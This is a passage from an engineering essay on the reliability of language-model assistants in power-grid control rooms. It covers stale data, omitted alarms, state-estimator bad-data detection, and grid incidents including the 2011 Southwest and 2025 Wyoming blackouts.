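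Next, the model chooses a tool. GridMind's contingency agent has four, which solve the starting case, run a full N-1 analysis, examine a specific outage, and fetch the status and results of earlier work. The operator's question needs a new N-1 analysis. Suppose the model instead fetches results from when the lines were carrying 900 megawatts. They show C at 450 megawatts after either loss, so the model replies that neither loss would overload C. The numbers come from a real calculation, but it is out of date. GridMind logs changes so that an agent can tell whether a saved result is still current. This protects against the error as long as the log is complete and the agent checks it.

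The solver also needs correct inputs. If the model grid lists C's limit as 600 megawatts, 525 will look safe. In 2003, FirstEnergy and its neighbours had different limits for the Sammis–Star line. A solver cannot determine which limit is right, or detect that a line the model grid shows as in service is actually out.

The calculation is probably the safest step, since engineers have long experience with these programs and know how to test them. A solver can still fail to find a solution, as MISO's state estimator did. GridMind checks for this and for whether the power flowing into the grid matches the power flowing out. If a check fails, the agent is designed to change the solver's settings, try another method or ask the user for clarification.

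Errors can also arise when the solver returns its results to the model. Jin and colleagues reproduce a session in which GridMind solved a standard grid with 118 nodes. Its answer listed demand of 4,242 megawatts and generation of 3,868, although generation has to cover demand and losses. The answer included a warning about the 374-megawatt gap and some possible explanations, but still described the solution quality as good. In a second session, GridMind repeated the warning, then analysed 186 possible failures and recommended new equipment.

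The discrepancy was probably a counting error. The session shows 53 generators, but the paper elsewhere lists 54 for the same grid, so the total may have left one out. If so, the calculation was sound and only the summary was wrong. An operator reading the answer could not have quickly confirmed this, and the checks neither resolved the discrepancy nor stopped the analysis.

On a real grid the solver returns thousands of numbers, and the model has to select the important ones. Jin and colleagues gave six language models, all from 2025 or earlier, the same tools and asked them to find the five most critical lines in the 118-node grid. Five models gave the same list and reported a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, gave a list that differed by one line and reported a worst overload of 165%. The researchers had no reference answer, but suggested that GPT-5 Mini might have found stress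 that the others missed.

If the 165% overload was real, five of the six models missed the worst case, which is more worrying than a mistake by one small model. Which lines are "most critical" is partly a matter of judgement, but the largest overload is a calculated value that an ordinary N-1 run with no language model could have settled. The printed session names the same five critical elements as the majority did but reports no overloads, and the loadings it quotes are below 5%. The two results cannot both be right for the same grid with the same limits, and loadings that low suggest that the limits in the file were placeholders.

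These details are hard to reconcile with the summary in Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind*, a feature article for general readers, that the system consistently produced correct results. The evidence for the scheduling agent is stronger because Jin and colleagues could compare its answers with those of a reference solver. All six models solved the 118-node case every time. But a high success rate at scheduling is weak evidence of success at contingency analysis, where the model has more to select and interpret.

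Finally, the model writes its explanation, where it can misstate a correct result. A slide from NREL (2025) illustrates how eGridGPT might answer an operator. In the example, a transmission path carries 2,453 megawatts and has a rating of 3,675, and the sample answer is that the path "can increase to 1,224 MW". The spare capacity is actually 1,222 megawatts, but the worse error is writing "to" instead of "by", because 1,224 megawatts is only half the present flow. This was an illustration and not a test result, but it is the kind of error that a busy reader misses.

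Rojas and colleagues propose that the verification gate check whether the result is physically possible and within limits, and whether every number in the answer matches the solver's output within a set tolerance. An answer must pass every check. For the question about line C, the gate would catch a model that wrote 552 megawatts instead of 525. It could easily pass the answer that used old results, because the solver had calculated 450 megawatts. It would also pass a correct answer about the wrong line, unless one of the checks compared the answer with the question. On the NREL slide, a check on numbers would catch 1,224 but not the word "to".

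A gate that rejects bad answers also leaves some requests unanswered. In tests by Rojas and colleagues, an agent that tried to fix problems found by contingency analysis succeeded in 17 of 39 cases. When the agent fails, the operator needs to know early enough to try something else.

### Tools for alarms

EPRI, a research institute funded by the power industry, has built an assistant called aLLarMa that answers plain-English questions about alarms and other grid data. An operator can ask it for voltage alarms, hourly alarm counts, or "chattering" alarms, which switch on and off repeatedly. The public demonstration covers a single substation and shows the results as a table and a diagram beside the model's explanation, so an operator can compare them. A recent version also suggests basic actions.

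The slides in EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) state that aLLarMa keeps operational data separate from the language model and that "by-design guardrails eliminate hallucinations", meaning plausible but false statements. They include no test results to support this. Keeping the data in a separate database may well stop a model from inventing an alarm, but the model could still retrieve the wrong alarms or explain them incorrectly.

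The National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, is working on a more ambitious platform called eGridGPT. It began as a 2024 proposal for an assistant that takes in live measurements, state estimates and contingency results along with the operator's question. In the design that Choi and colleagues describe, the model suggests actions and the software tests them on a digital twin, a simulation that follows the real grid. The software discards suggestions that work badly or could cause a major outage. The operator can add complications to the simulation, such as a failed communication link, before choosing among the remaining suggestions. A person has to make the final decision because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

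The only result in the 2024 report is for a much smaller task, matching the names of equipment in a live grid model with those in a planning model. Mistral 7B, a small language model, did this in less than a minute, compared with several weeks by hand. The researchers then used the matches to bring a planning model into line with live conditions and simulated a disturbance. The flow on one major path and the frequency at one location were very close to those from the utility's own live model. This work is useful, but it did not test whether eGridGPT gives operators good advice. Choi and colleagues also give no error rate for the matches, and equipment elsewhere on the grid could be mismatched even though these two results agree closely.

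SEA-IT (SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool) applies the platform to alarms. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides by Kroposki from December 2025, gives an example in which an operator asks the tool to check the alarms and run simulations. The software takes the alarms from their database, adds operating instructions and passes both to the language models. The models call other tools and return a diagnosis with proposals, and the operator answers yes or no to each proposal. The first proposal is to restart a communication link because measurements from many substations have stopped. Another is to rerun a power flow calculation because lines are overloaded, and a third is to change generator output because the frequency is falling.

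These proposals look alike on the screen but carry very different risks. Rerunning a calculation unnecessarily wastes a little time, restarting a link could interrupt the measurements that still arrive through it, and changing generation alters the grid itself. If answering yes makes the software carry out the change, SEA-IT sits between the operator and the controls as well as between the alarms and the operator. Rojas and colleagues distinguish read tools, which fetch or calculate information, from write tools, which change something outside the model, and recommend putting write tools behind safeguards such as simulation, rule checks and human approval. A yes-or-no prompt provides human approval, but the operator may have only the tool's own diagnosis to base it on.

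By June 2026 the laboratory had a SEA-IT dashboard, funded by the US Department of Energy, that ran a model on local computers. Choi (2026) presented it in *Control Room of the Future* but did not name a utility that uses it or give any measurements of its performance. Choi also listed obstacles to using AI in grid operation. Confidentiality agreements keep grid data out of training sets, language models produce probable text that need not obey the grid's physical laws, and an extreme event may be absent from a model's training data. This last obstacle is a particular problem for an alarm tool, because operators would need it most during rare emergencies, for which there is the least data to train or test it.

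## Missing alarms and incomplete summaries

An operator who hears no alarms normally concludes that the grid is fine. That conclusion is sound only while the alarm processor works, because a stalled processor also produces no alarms. In 2003, a FirstEnergy operator cited the lack of alarms when a neighbouring utility called and correctly reported that a line had tripped.

A long enough gap between alarms suggests that the alarm system may have failed. If a control room's 1,000 daily alarms arrived independently of one another, a ten-minute gap would occur about once a day and a 20-minute gap about once in three years. Real alarms come in bursts, so long gaps are more common than this. But FirstEnergy's alarms had been silent for 51 minutes when the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped, and a simple timer could have detected this. Busy operators are much worse than a timer at noticing that alarms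 have stopped arriving.

### Heartbeats and test alarms

Engineers usually guard against silent failure with a heartbeat, a short signal that a working program sends at regular intervals. A watchdog, which is a separate program or device, raises an alarm if the signal stops. The watchdog needs its own route to the operator, such as a buzzer that does not depend on the alarm processor, because a failure in the alarm processor would otherwise block the watchdog's warning too.

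The value of a heartbeat depends on which part of the program sends it. The simplest check only confirms that the alarm program is running. A program stuck in an endless loop still passes, which is how FirstEnergy's IT staff came to believe at 15:08 that they had fixed the problem. A heartbeat from a separate timer inside the program has the same weakness, because the timer can keep running while the rest of the program is stuck. It is better for the program to send the heartbeat only after it has processed an alarm or found its queue empty, so that a stall stops the signal. Even then, the watchdog would not detect a fault further along, such as a display that no longer receives alarms.

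A test alarm can check the whole route from a substation to the operator's desk. For example, substation equipment could report a change on a dummy breaker every minute. The report would travel through SCADA and the alarm processor like any other, and a watchdog at the operator's desk would sound a buzzer if two in a row failed to arrive. At FirstEnergy, this would have warned the operators by about 14:17, 48 minutes before Harding–Chamberlin tripped and 85 minutes before one of them told the IT staff about the problem. HSI's *CIP Latent Vulnerability*, a guide to security controls at utilities, recommends end-to-end tests of substation alarms.

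### Alarms that were switched off or set wrongly

A successful test alarm shows that one alarm got through, but others may still be switched off. According to Certrec's *Summary of NERC Penalties*, Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a reliability coordinator in the central United States, had the alarm flags in its contingency analysis program off for certain 345- and 500-kilovolt facilities from 1 January 2016 to 15 May 2017. During that time, the program could find a problem on one of these facilities without alerting anyone, and a daily test alarm on any other line would still have passed. Finding this kind of gap requires comparing the alarm settings with a list of the equipment that should have alarms.

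NERC found that operators at Canadian reliability coordinators also learned late of several EMS failures because alarms were badly configured. The coordinators reported 16 failures in 2019 and 2020, and lost the state estimator or contingency analysis in 15 of them. The median failure lasted 90 minutes in 2019 and 44 minutes in 2020. NERC had published a lesson in 2019 on using better alarms to detect trouble with state estimators and contingency analysis.

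NERC also found that none of the EMS failures transmission companies reported from 2018 to 2020 began with an alarm problem. This is only partly reassuring, because a company cannot report a failure it has not noticed. NERC advised companies to work out which alarms they need and what could make their alarms fail or go unnoticed.

A program can also keep producing results after its data have stopped changing. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a case, published in April 2022, in which a state estimator kept solving with power measurements that had stopped updating. A watchdog that checked only for fresh solutions would not have detected this. PJM's *NERC Lessons Learned* (2022) reports that the company involved added alerts for analogue measurements, such as power flows, that do not update for 15 minutes, and for digital ones, such as breaker positions, that do not update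 for an hour. An hour is a long time in an emergency; the 2003 cascade began an hour after the loss of the Harding–Chamberlin line.

### Alarm floods and expert systems

Operators can also miss an important alarm during an alarm flood, when too many others arrive with it. *A Comprehensive Review of Alarm Processing in Power Systems* (2024) cites an industrial system that exploded after 275 alarms in 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. It also cites the fatal accident at BP's Texas City refinery, where operators never received crucial alarms.

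From the 1980s, engineers tried to handle alarm floods with expert systems, programs that apply if–then rules gathered from specialists. *Alarm processing in support of operators of power systems* (Avouris, Semitekos and Halvatzaras) describes one called EXPAPEN, built for a large control centre. *Intelligent alarm processing in power systems* (Kirschen and Wollenberg, 1992) reviews the field and reports that several so-called alarm processors were really fault diagnosis systems, which identify the equipment that failed rather than give the operator a clearer picture of the whole disturbance.

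Some of the filtering rules were simple, such as removing every alarm from a local line that was out of service, or hiding minor alarms once a related major one had appeared. Others compared incoming alarms with a list of foreseeable incidents and discarded any that did not fit. All of these rules can hide something important. If the records wrongly show a line as out of service, the program will hide real alarms from it, and a filter built around foreseeable incidents may discard the evidence of an unforeseen one. But an engineer can at least read the rules to find out what they will hide.

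Some diagnosis programs can even work out that an alarm is missing. In one method from the 2024 review, *e* is 1 if a fault has occurred, *a* is 1 if its alarm has arrived, and *f* is 1 if that alarm has failed. The program has to satisfy

*f* + *a* ≥ *e*

so it can propose a fault without its alarm only by counting the alarm as failed. A similar condition makes it attribute every alarm received either to a fault or to a false alarm. The program then looks for the explanation with the fewest faults, failed alarms and false alarms in total. Suppose a fault on a line should cause four alarms and only three arrive. One fault and one failed alarm make a total of two, while no fault and three false alarms make three. The program therefore reports a fault and can name the alarm that never came.

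Few control rooms adopted these systems. According to *Intelligent monitoring of distribution automation* (2012), collecting the rules or building the models took so much work that use of the systems remained limited beyond some key installations. Neural networks, which learn from examples, needed retraining whenever the layout of the grid changed. Engineers were also wary of them because their results came without explanations. Language models remove much of the work of writing rules because they can process alarm messages and operating procedures as written. But they have no set of rules that an engineer can read to learn which alarms they will leave out.

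### How a summary loses an alarm

A stalled alarm processor stops producing alarms, but an assistant that drops one alarm out of ten still delivers a summary that arrives on time and reads well. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains why such omissions are hard to detect. A checker can compare a false statement with the source, but an omission leaves nothing in the summary to compare. Rojas and colleagues propose a verification gate that checks the numbers in an answer against the solver's output. This gate would pass a summary that described nine alarms accurately and omitted the tenth.

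An alarm can be missing from a summary because the system filtered it out before it reached the model. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models for analysing computer logs, found that most summarising systems organise the log and then select the important entries before the model writes the summary. The quality of the summary depends heavily on which entries the model receives.

An assistant that rarely drops a critical alarm can still produce many incomplete summaries. Suppose there are ten critical alarms and the assistant has a 98% chance of keeping each one, independently of the others. The chance of keeping all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so about 18% of summaries will omit at least one. With 50 critical alarms, about 64% of summaries will. To reduce the share of incomplete summaries to 1% with ten alarms, the assistant would need about a 99.9% chance of keeping each one.

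Real omissions are unlikely to be independent, since an assistant might drop every alarm from one substation. In the extreme case, it keeps either all ten alarms or none. Only 2% of summaries would then be incomplete, but each would omit all ten of the emergency's alarms.

The assistant may also stop receiving alarms altogether. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, tested a similar situation with 69 cases built from real US weather alerts and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the model received the alerts, none of its answers wrongly implied that there was no danger. Without them, 26 of the 69 answers (38%) did. When Fadurudeen instructed the model to disclose that it could not see live alerts, it did so in 12 answers, but 31 (45%) still wrongly implied that there was no danger. The increase from 26 to 31 could be due to chance.

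This was a small study, and Fadurudeen both built the system and graded the answers. Still, it suggests that developers should not rely on a model to report when its data is missing. Ordinary software can check the heartbeat of the alarm feed and replace the summary with a warning if the feed is down. Checking the wording of the answers is much less reliable. Fadurudeen's automatic search for reassuring phrases found only 4 of the 57 misleading answers, because none of them said outright that there was no alert.

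Test alarms are also less informative when they pass through a language model. In the weather study, ten apparent tsunami warnings were test messages, and the model identified at least one of them as a test. A model that treats test alarms differently may handle them correctly and still drop real ones. Even if the model cannot distinguish the two, a test alarm's appearance in a summary proves only that the route is working, not that the summary includes everything else.

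### Measured omissions

The developers of aLLarMa and SEA-IT, the two assistants built for grid alarms, have not published how often their tools leave out an important alarm. The closest measurements come from other fields.

Omissions are a common fault in medical summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI summaries of patient records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. In their own test, Lin and colleagues used software to find possible omissions in summaries of 25 hospital stays and showed two doctors the ten most likely for each. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 of the ten, about 18 times the number per summary in the earlier review. The summaries were different, but part of the gap probably arose because the doctors were given possible omissions to check instead of having to find them unaided.

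*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) tested 14 language models on a task closer to control-room work, summarising computer failures from logs. The 90 logs were synthetic but based on real incident reports, and averaged 56,000 entries. The best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.73 out of 1, just below the paper's 0.75 threshold for reliability. It usually got the overall diagnosis right, but the main problem in its worst-supported summaries was missing or misread critical evidence. It also took about seven minutes per log, which is slow for an emergency. Newer models may well be better and faster.

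A system for cloud computing alerts did better on a narrower task. According to *AlertGuardian* (2026), its summaries were right about whether action was needed in 98.5% of cases, but only 86.5% without retrieval. These figures do not separate missed problems from false alarms, and a missed problem is usually much worse.

*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that investigate security alerts, separately measures how many attacks an agent catches and how many harmless alerts it dismisses, because an agent that calls every alert an attack will catch every attack but is useless. The combined score gives more weight to missed attacks. Experienced human analysts catch about 85–90% of real incidents and correctly dismiss 70–80% of harmless alerts. Since people also miss incidents, an assistant can be worth having even if it sometimes leaves out an alarm.

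The practitioners on the panel at the 2026 engineering conference gave only general advice on missed events. Khuhro adds that the panel wanted separate validation for each balancing authority, because good results at one may not transfer to another. The panel also advised comparing AI with older methods. A developer could do this by running an old rule-based alarm filter alongside the assistant and investigating any alarm that only the filter kept.

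Such testing takes a lot of data. If an assistant keeps all 150 critical alarms in a test, the tester can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 2%. To show a miss rate below 0.1% at the same confidence level, the tester would need to see it keep about 3,000 in a row. Real emergencies are too rare to supply that many alarms quickly, so testers would need recorded or simulated alarm floods, and their results would depend on how realistic those were.

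### Keeping the full alarm list on screen

Developers can reply that the full alarm list stays on the screen, so the operator can always find what the summary left out. This is an advantage over FirstEnergy's situation in 2003, when the list stopped updating. On an ordinary day, an operator can read both and will probably notice an omission.

The reply is much weaker during a flood of alarms. At one alarm a second, the list grows by 300 entries in five minutes, and an operator who needs a summary won't have time to read them all. In 2003, MISO's operators had alarms for FirstEnergy's breakers in front of them and still missed the important ones.

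Software is still poor at detecting omissions in ordinary prose. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested existing methods on pairs of meeting summaries, one complete and one incomplete. The best of these methods picked out the incomplete summary 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their own method reached 76–83%, but they had to tell it which fact to look for, and a simpler version dropped to about 60% once they corrected for the effect of wording.

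Alarms are easier to check than prose because each one can carry an identifier. The assistant could list the identifiers of the alarms its summary covers, and an ordinary program could compare that list with the critical alarms received and display any missing ones. This would catch every omitted alarm that somebody had marked as critical, but the assistant could still list an alarm and describe it wrongly.

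The check therefore depends on how accurately the alarms are marked. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026) tested ways to find the root cause of simulated alarm floods in telephone and data networks, where nearly half the alarms were unrelated background. Neither a language model that ranked the possible causes nor an agent that could query the network did better than a simple rule. But the rule worked because the simulator marked root-cause alarms as critical, and real networks may do so less often. On a power grid, the importance of an alarm also changes with conditions. The loss of a 138-kilovolt line may be routine in the morning but critical in the afternoon, when the larger lines around it are out of service.

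Control-room assistants can fail silently, as energy management software has. The alarm feed can stop unnoticed, though heartbeats and end-to-end test alarms can still detect this. But an assistant can pass those tests and then omit a critical alarm from its next summary, so software has to check every summary against the alarms it is supposed to cover.

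## Correct software working from wrong data

A program can run as its designers intended and still mislead an operator if its data are wrong. MISO's state estimator failed on 14 August 2003 because its model showed tripped lines as in service. The failure was visible because the program could not fit the model to the measurements. A language model does not calculate such a fit, so it can pass on the same wrong line status without warning.

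### How a state estimator finds bad data

In the 1960s, engineers tried to run an ordinary power flow calculation on live readings, but it failed because the readings contradicted one another. A state estimator instead looks for the voltages that best match all the readings.

Let *x* stand for the voltages at every bus, a bus being a junction where lines, generators and customers connect. Meter *i* reads *zᵢ*. If the voltages were *x* and the model were right, a perfect meter would read *hᵢ*(*x*). The meter's typical error is *σᵢ*. The estimator chooses the *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

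*J*(*x*) = Σ [(*zᵢ* − *hᵢ*(*x*)) / *σᵢ*]²

Each term is the gap between a reading and the model, divided by that meter's typical error. More accurate meters therefore carry more weight, and squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones. The gap that remains at the best fit is called the residual.

Residuals can expose an error only when there are more readings than unknowns. If two meters on the same line read 200 and 300 megawatts, something is wrong, but with only one meter, there is no second reading to check it against. When the model is right and the meters have only ordinary random errors, *J* follows a chi-square distribution whose mean is the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. The bad-data test compares *J* with a threshold that ordinary errors would exceed, say, 1% of the time. If *J* is higher, the program discards the reading whose residual is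 largest relative to its normal variation and solves again.

### One wrong line status

Suppose three buses are connected in a triangle by lines with equal reactance, the main part of a line's impedance. Generators at bus 1 send 300 megawatts to customers at bus 3, and bus 2 has neither generators nor customers. The route through bus 2 has twice the reactance of the direct line, so it carries half as much power, 100 megawatts compared with 200.

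Line 1–2 then trips, and the direct line has to carry all 300 megawatts. If nobody has updated the status of line 1–2, the model still calculates the old flows.

| Meter | Reading (MW) | Model with line 1–2 wrongly in service (MW) | Mismatch (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power leaving bus 1 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Direct line 1–3 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Line 1–2 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
| Line 2–3 | 0 | 100 | −100 |
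| Power arriving at bus 3 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The only unknown is how much power bus 1 is sending. If each meter is typically off by 3 megawatts, the best fit is 300 megawatts and *J* is 3 × (100/3)², or about 3,333. With five readings and one unknown, ordinary errors would push *J* above 13.3 only 1% of the time, so the 100-megawatt mismatch is a warning. Discarding any one meter would not make the others agree, which suggests a fault in the model.

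With fewer meters, the test can go wrong. Suppose there are meters only at bus 1, at bus 3 and on the direct line. The best fit is now 327 megawatts sent, of which the direct line carries 218, and *J* is still far too high. The direct line's reading is furthest from the model, so the program discards it, even though it is the only reading that could have corrected the program's error. The other two meters both read 300 megawatts, so the test passes, and the program reports 200 megawatts on a line that is carrying 300.

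The incorrect status also makes the contingency analysis wrong. The route through bus 2 is already broken, so if the direct line failed, customers at bus 3 would lose their supply. In the model, the power would flow through bus 2 instead.

### When the program fails to solve

On a real grid, the estimator starts from a guess and improves it in steps until the steps become very small. When the data and the model conflict badly, the steps may never become small enough, leaving the operator without a new estimate and contingency analysis without a starting point. NERC's *Importance of State Estimator Save Cases and Troubleshooting Guide* (2015) discusses a case in which the estimator failed for 37 minutes and caused contingency analysis to fail too. The estimator's failure lasted longer than the 30 minutes operators have to restore N-1 security.

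When a state estimator fails to solve, the failure alone does not show the cause, and the grid may be operating normally. NERC reported in 2018 that several companies' estimators had stopped working because a neighbour had changed its network. The neighbour sent correct readings, but the companies' models still showed the old layout. In a 2017 case, the estimator itself generated invalid numbers, like those produced by dividing by zero, which spread through its calculations until it failed.

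NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a company that received its neighbours' data through two groups of servers. The database on the backup group had become corrupted. The position of each entry had shifted, so values were attached to the wrong equipment. When the estimator switched to the backup, hundreds of devices appeared to change status, and parts of the modelled grid split off from the rest. The company's own SCADA was unaffected. Its staff asked their reliability coordinator to watch for contingencies and used a simpler backup calculation until they had restarted the servers.

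Operators therefore need help identifying which kind of failure they have. NERC recommended that estimators automatically save the cases they cannot solve, and that operators have an online troubleshooting guide and refresher training that covers recent failures.

Even when the estimator is working, contingency analysis can fail in a similar way for a single simulated line outage, when the program cannot find a stable condition for the grid after the line is lost. The cause may be a flaw in the model, but the failure may also mean that no stable condition exists and the voltage would collapse. An operator who dismisses the failure as a software problem may therefore overlook the most serious result the program can give.

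### The Southwest blackout of 2011

A model can also be wrong because it leaves out part of the grid. On 8 September 2011, a 500-kilovolt line from Arizona towards San Diego tripped during maintenance, as Mirheydar (2012) notes in *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations*. Within 11 minutes, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California had lost power. A joint investigation by the federal energy regulator and the reliability organisation (FERC and NERC, 2012) found that the grid had not been N-1 secure. The line had tripped several times before, most recently two months earlier, without causing a cascade.

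When the line tripped, its power moved to other routes, including the Imperial Irrigation District's 92-kilovolt network. Some companies did not treat this network as part of the main grid because of its low voltage, although earlier studies had indicated that it mattered. The network's transformers at Coachella Valley overloaded. Their protection was set to disconnect them at 127% of their normal rating, so close to the emergency rating of 110% that operators had too little time to reduce the load.

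FERC and NERC found that many companies' state estimators and contingency analysis programs used models that represented neighbouring grids incompletely or inaccurately. A program could therefore work properly and still miss a danger in a neighbouring grid. If the companies had included the low-voltage equipment in their studies and monitored it with alarms, they might have avoided the cascade. Besides the poor models, some companies' tools were inadequate or not operational.

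For *Perspectives on Real-Time Grid Operating Technologies to Manage Reliability*, Whitely, Isenmonger and Eto (2013) interviewed staff at grid organisations across western North America. They found that operators sometimes did not rely on the programs because they knew the models contained errors, showed the wrong layout or lacked current data from neighbours. Distrusting a bad tool is sensible, but operators may then also ignore it when it is right.

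### Wyoming, 13 November 2025

Operators in Wyoming faced the same problem 14 years later. WECC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026), an investigation by the western grid's reliability organisation and NERC, describes a cascade that cut power to about 250,000 customers. It began when the utility PacifiCorp took the 500-kilovolt Aeolus–Clover line out of service for planned work.

An automatic scheme normally disconnected wind generation if a major line at Aeolus was lost. PacifiCorp raised the scheme's trigger level above the current flow so that it would not operate during the switching. This followed the company's manual, but it left the grid without that automatic protection. PacifiCorp then checked its contingency analysis, which showed no violations.

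The program had calculated that the voltage at Aeolus would fall to 450 kilovolts, which should have counted as a violation, but nobody had enabled the low-voltage alarms for that equipment when it entered service in 2020. The calculated voltage was also too high. For 43% of the generating units in the model, the limits on reactive power were missing or not set up properly, so the simulated generators could support the voltage with reactive power that the real ones could not produce. When the operator opened the breaker at 12:43, the voltage fell to 138 kilovolts in about a third of a second. Within six seconds, 33 transmission lines were out.

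A state estimator's residuals could hardly have exposed the missing generator limits. Residuals compare a model with measurements of the grid's present condition, and these limits mattered only once the voltage had started to fall. Until then, a model without the limits could match every measurement and still be wrong about what would happen next.

RC West, CAISO's reliability coordination service, did have a warning from its contingency analysis, which showed dangerously low voltages and had several unsolved cases around Aeolus. But the area had produced about 64 unsolved cases in the previous two months, and separate studies had shown no real problem behind them. RC West also did not know that PacifiCorp had effectively disarmed the scheme. No alarm reported the change, and the only sign on RC West's display was a small box that went from solid to empty. RC West's staff doubted the results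 and asked an engineer to investigate. They expected PacifiCorp to reduce wind generation before switching, while PacifiCorp believed no reduction was necessary.

SPP, the neighbouring coordinator, assumed that the scheme was still armed, so its analysis found nothing of concern. Two of the three organisations had reassuring results that were wrong for different reasons, so a majority vote among the programs would have favoured the wrong answer.

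Bad data also slowed the recovery. Black Hills Energy's northern network had lost power, but its displays took each line's status from its breakers. Many breakers were still closed, so dead lines appeared to be in service. When PacifiCorp restored power to part of that network without warning, Black Hills did not immediately notice. Meanwhile, RC West's data from SPP had frozen at 12:20 and stayed that way for 64 minutes. With much of the affected area hidden from it, RC West decided it did not yet need its restoration plan.

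### Wrong data and automatic orders

Wrong data do more direct harm when the software can issue instructions. *Lessons Learned Summary* (Hackman, 2017) describes a balancing authority whose dispatch software chose which power plants should run and how much they should produce. Because the data it needed from another system was not properly defined, the software received incomplete data and ordered a large, unwanted cut in generation. Operators noticed and tried to intervene but could not block or override some of the instructions. For almost 20 minutes, supply and demand were out of balance and the grid's frequency was off target as a result.

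The company corrected the data transfer and worked on stronger automatic limits to block extreme instructions and better ways for operators to step in. The last two changes matter because they do not require anyone to foresee the specific data error. PJM describes a similar case from 2023, in which an error in translating a new grid model led automatic generation control to send invalid instructions to power plants.

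### What an assistant does with a stale status

A control-room assistant depends on the same records. If an operator on the three-bus grid asks whether line 1–2 is in service, and the assistant retrieves the record from before the trip, it will answer yes. The answer matches the record, so a check that compares the answer with its source will pass it.

A capable assistant that also has the meter readings may well detect that 300 megawatts on the direct line is too much, and may even suggest that line 1–2 has tripped. But the way it produces text doesn't force it to make the comparison. A state estimator calculates *J* every time it runs, whereas an assistant makes the equivalent check only if the right readings are in its input and it happens to use them.

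Even after noticing a conflict, the assistant may explain it away. It could suggest, plausibly but wrongly, that demand at bus 3 has risen. With all three lines in service, the direct line carries two-thirds of the power, so 300 megawatts on that line would require 450 in total, but the meter at bus 3 still reads 300. An operator could disprove the explanation with one multiplication, but may be too busy to do it. GridMind similarly offered possible reasons for the gap between generation and demand in its own answer.

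GridMind's tests used no live data, so its success rates are weak evidence of how it would handle an outdated breaker status. The closest evidence is Fadurudeen's weather study, in which a model without live alerts often implied there was no danger. An outdated status is harder for an assistant to handle than missing data, because it looks like a complete answer.

Data can also go stale during a conversation, because the results of earlier tool calls usually stay in the model's input. If an operator asks about line 1–2 at 14:00 and follows up at 14:20, the assistant may reuse the 14:00 result.

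Outdated procedures are harder to detect because no meter measures them. Suppose engineers have lowered the limit on the direct line from 320 megawatts to 250. An assistant that retrieves the old procedure will tell the operator that 300 megawatts is acceptable. Every reading is correct, the state estimator solves, and the citation leads to a genuine company document, so the only sign of trouble is the document's date.

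A current document can mislead too. The Wyoming scheme was designed to disconnect wind generation when a major line at Aeolus was lost. An assistant that retrieved a description of the scheme that morning could have explained the design accurately and still left the operator believing that the scheme would operate, because the description didn't include the current trigger setting the operator needed.

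Assistants may still be useful for finding such conflicts. A language model can read outage notes, shift logs and switching orders, which a state estimator cannot. At MISO in 2003, an assistant with access to the outage schedule, the analyst's result and PJM's records could have pointed out the conflict between them and suggested calling PJM. In Wyoming, it could have pointed out that PacifiCorp and SPP were making opposite assumptions about the automatic scheme, but it would have needed both organisations' data, and the lack of shared data was a large part of the problem.

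Software that uses only the assistant's data cannot supply information missing from that data. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) found, in tests on a simulated distribution grid, that a safety check using the same data as the assistant can share its error, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The same applies when the assistant checks its own answer, or when a second assistant checks it using the same records.

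### Time stamps, quality flags and independent readings

The simplest protection is to give every value a time stamp and have ordinary software calculate its age. The stamp has to record when the substation last reported the value. If a server adds a new stamp each time it passes the value on, a frozen reading will always look fresh. Software also has to distinguish the last report from the last change, since a breaker may correctly stay closed for months. When a value is too old to answer the question, the software can withhold it from the assistant or show the operator its age beside the answer. Procedures likewise need an index that holds only the versions in force.

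Control systems can also attach a quality flag to a reading, which marks it as suspect, out of date or entered by hand. The flag is easy to lose when software turns a table of readings into text for a language model. Without it, an operator who sees "line 1–2 is in service" cannot tell whether a breaker reported that five seconds ago or a colleague typed it in last week. In the 2020 case, staff manually set some of their neighbours' devices to appear closed so that the estimator would work again. This was a reasonable repair, but manual entries need particular care because they become new errors if the real device later opens and nobody removes the override.

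A quality flag can itself cause software to use wrong data. In the same case, the estimator switched to the backup data because the primary data was flagged as suspect, but the backup data was corrupt. NERC recommended a display that shows the values from every source beside the estimator's result, with differences and quality problems marked in colour. An assistant could use the same comparison. If the sources disagree, it should give each value and its source instead of choosing one without comment.

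A reading from an independent source gives stronger protection because it can reveal an unflagged error. WECC advised companies to look for equipment whose status depends on a single piece of data and to add another where feasible, such as using voltage as well as breaker position to decide whether a line is live. A line with closed breakers and no voltage would then have stood out on Black Hills Energy's displays. The readings must originate separately, because two screens that take their status from the same breaker contact will both show the same error if that contact is wrong.

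People can also be an independent source. In a case NERC published in 2018, a company did not discover that half of its contingency lists were switched off until its reliability coordinator phoned about a particular contingency. Somebody running an offline study had accidentally changed the live system's settings. An assistant that summarised the company's own results could not have detected that half of them were missing.

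Developers can also supply the warning that language models lack by having ordinary software attach the state estimator's *J*, its largest residuals and the time of its last good solution to every answer about power flows. The software should display these separately from the model's text, so that the assistant cannot omit them or explain them away. Given enough meters, this would have exposed the wrong status of line 1–2. It would not have helped with the old procedure or the missing generator limits in Wyoming.

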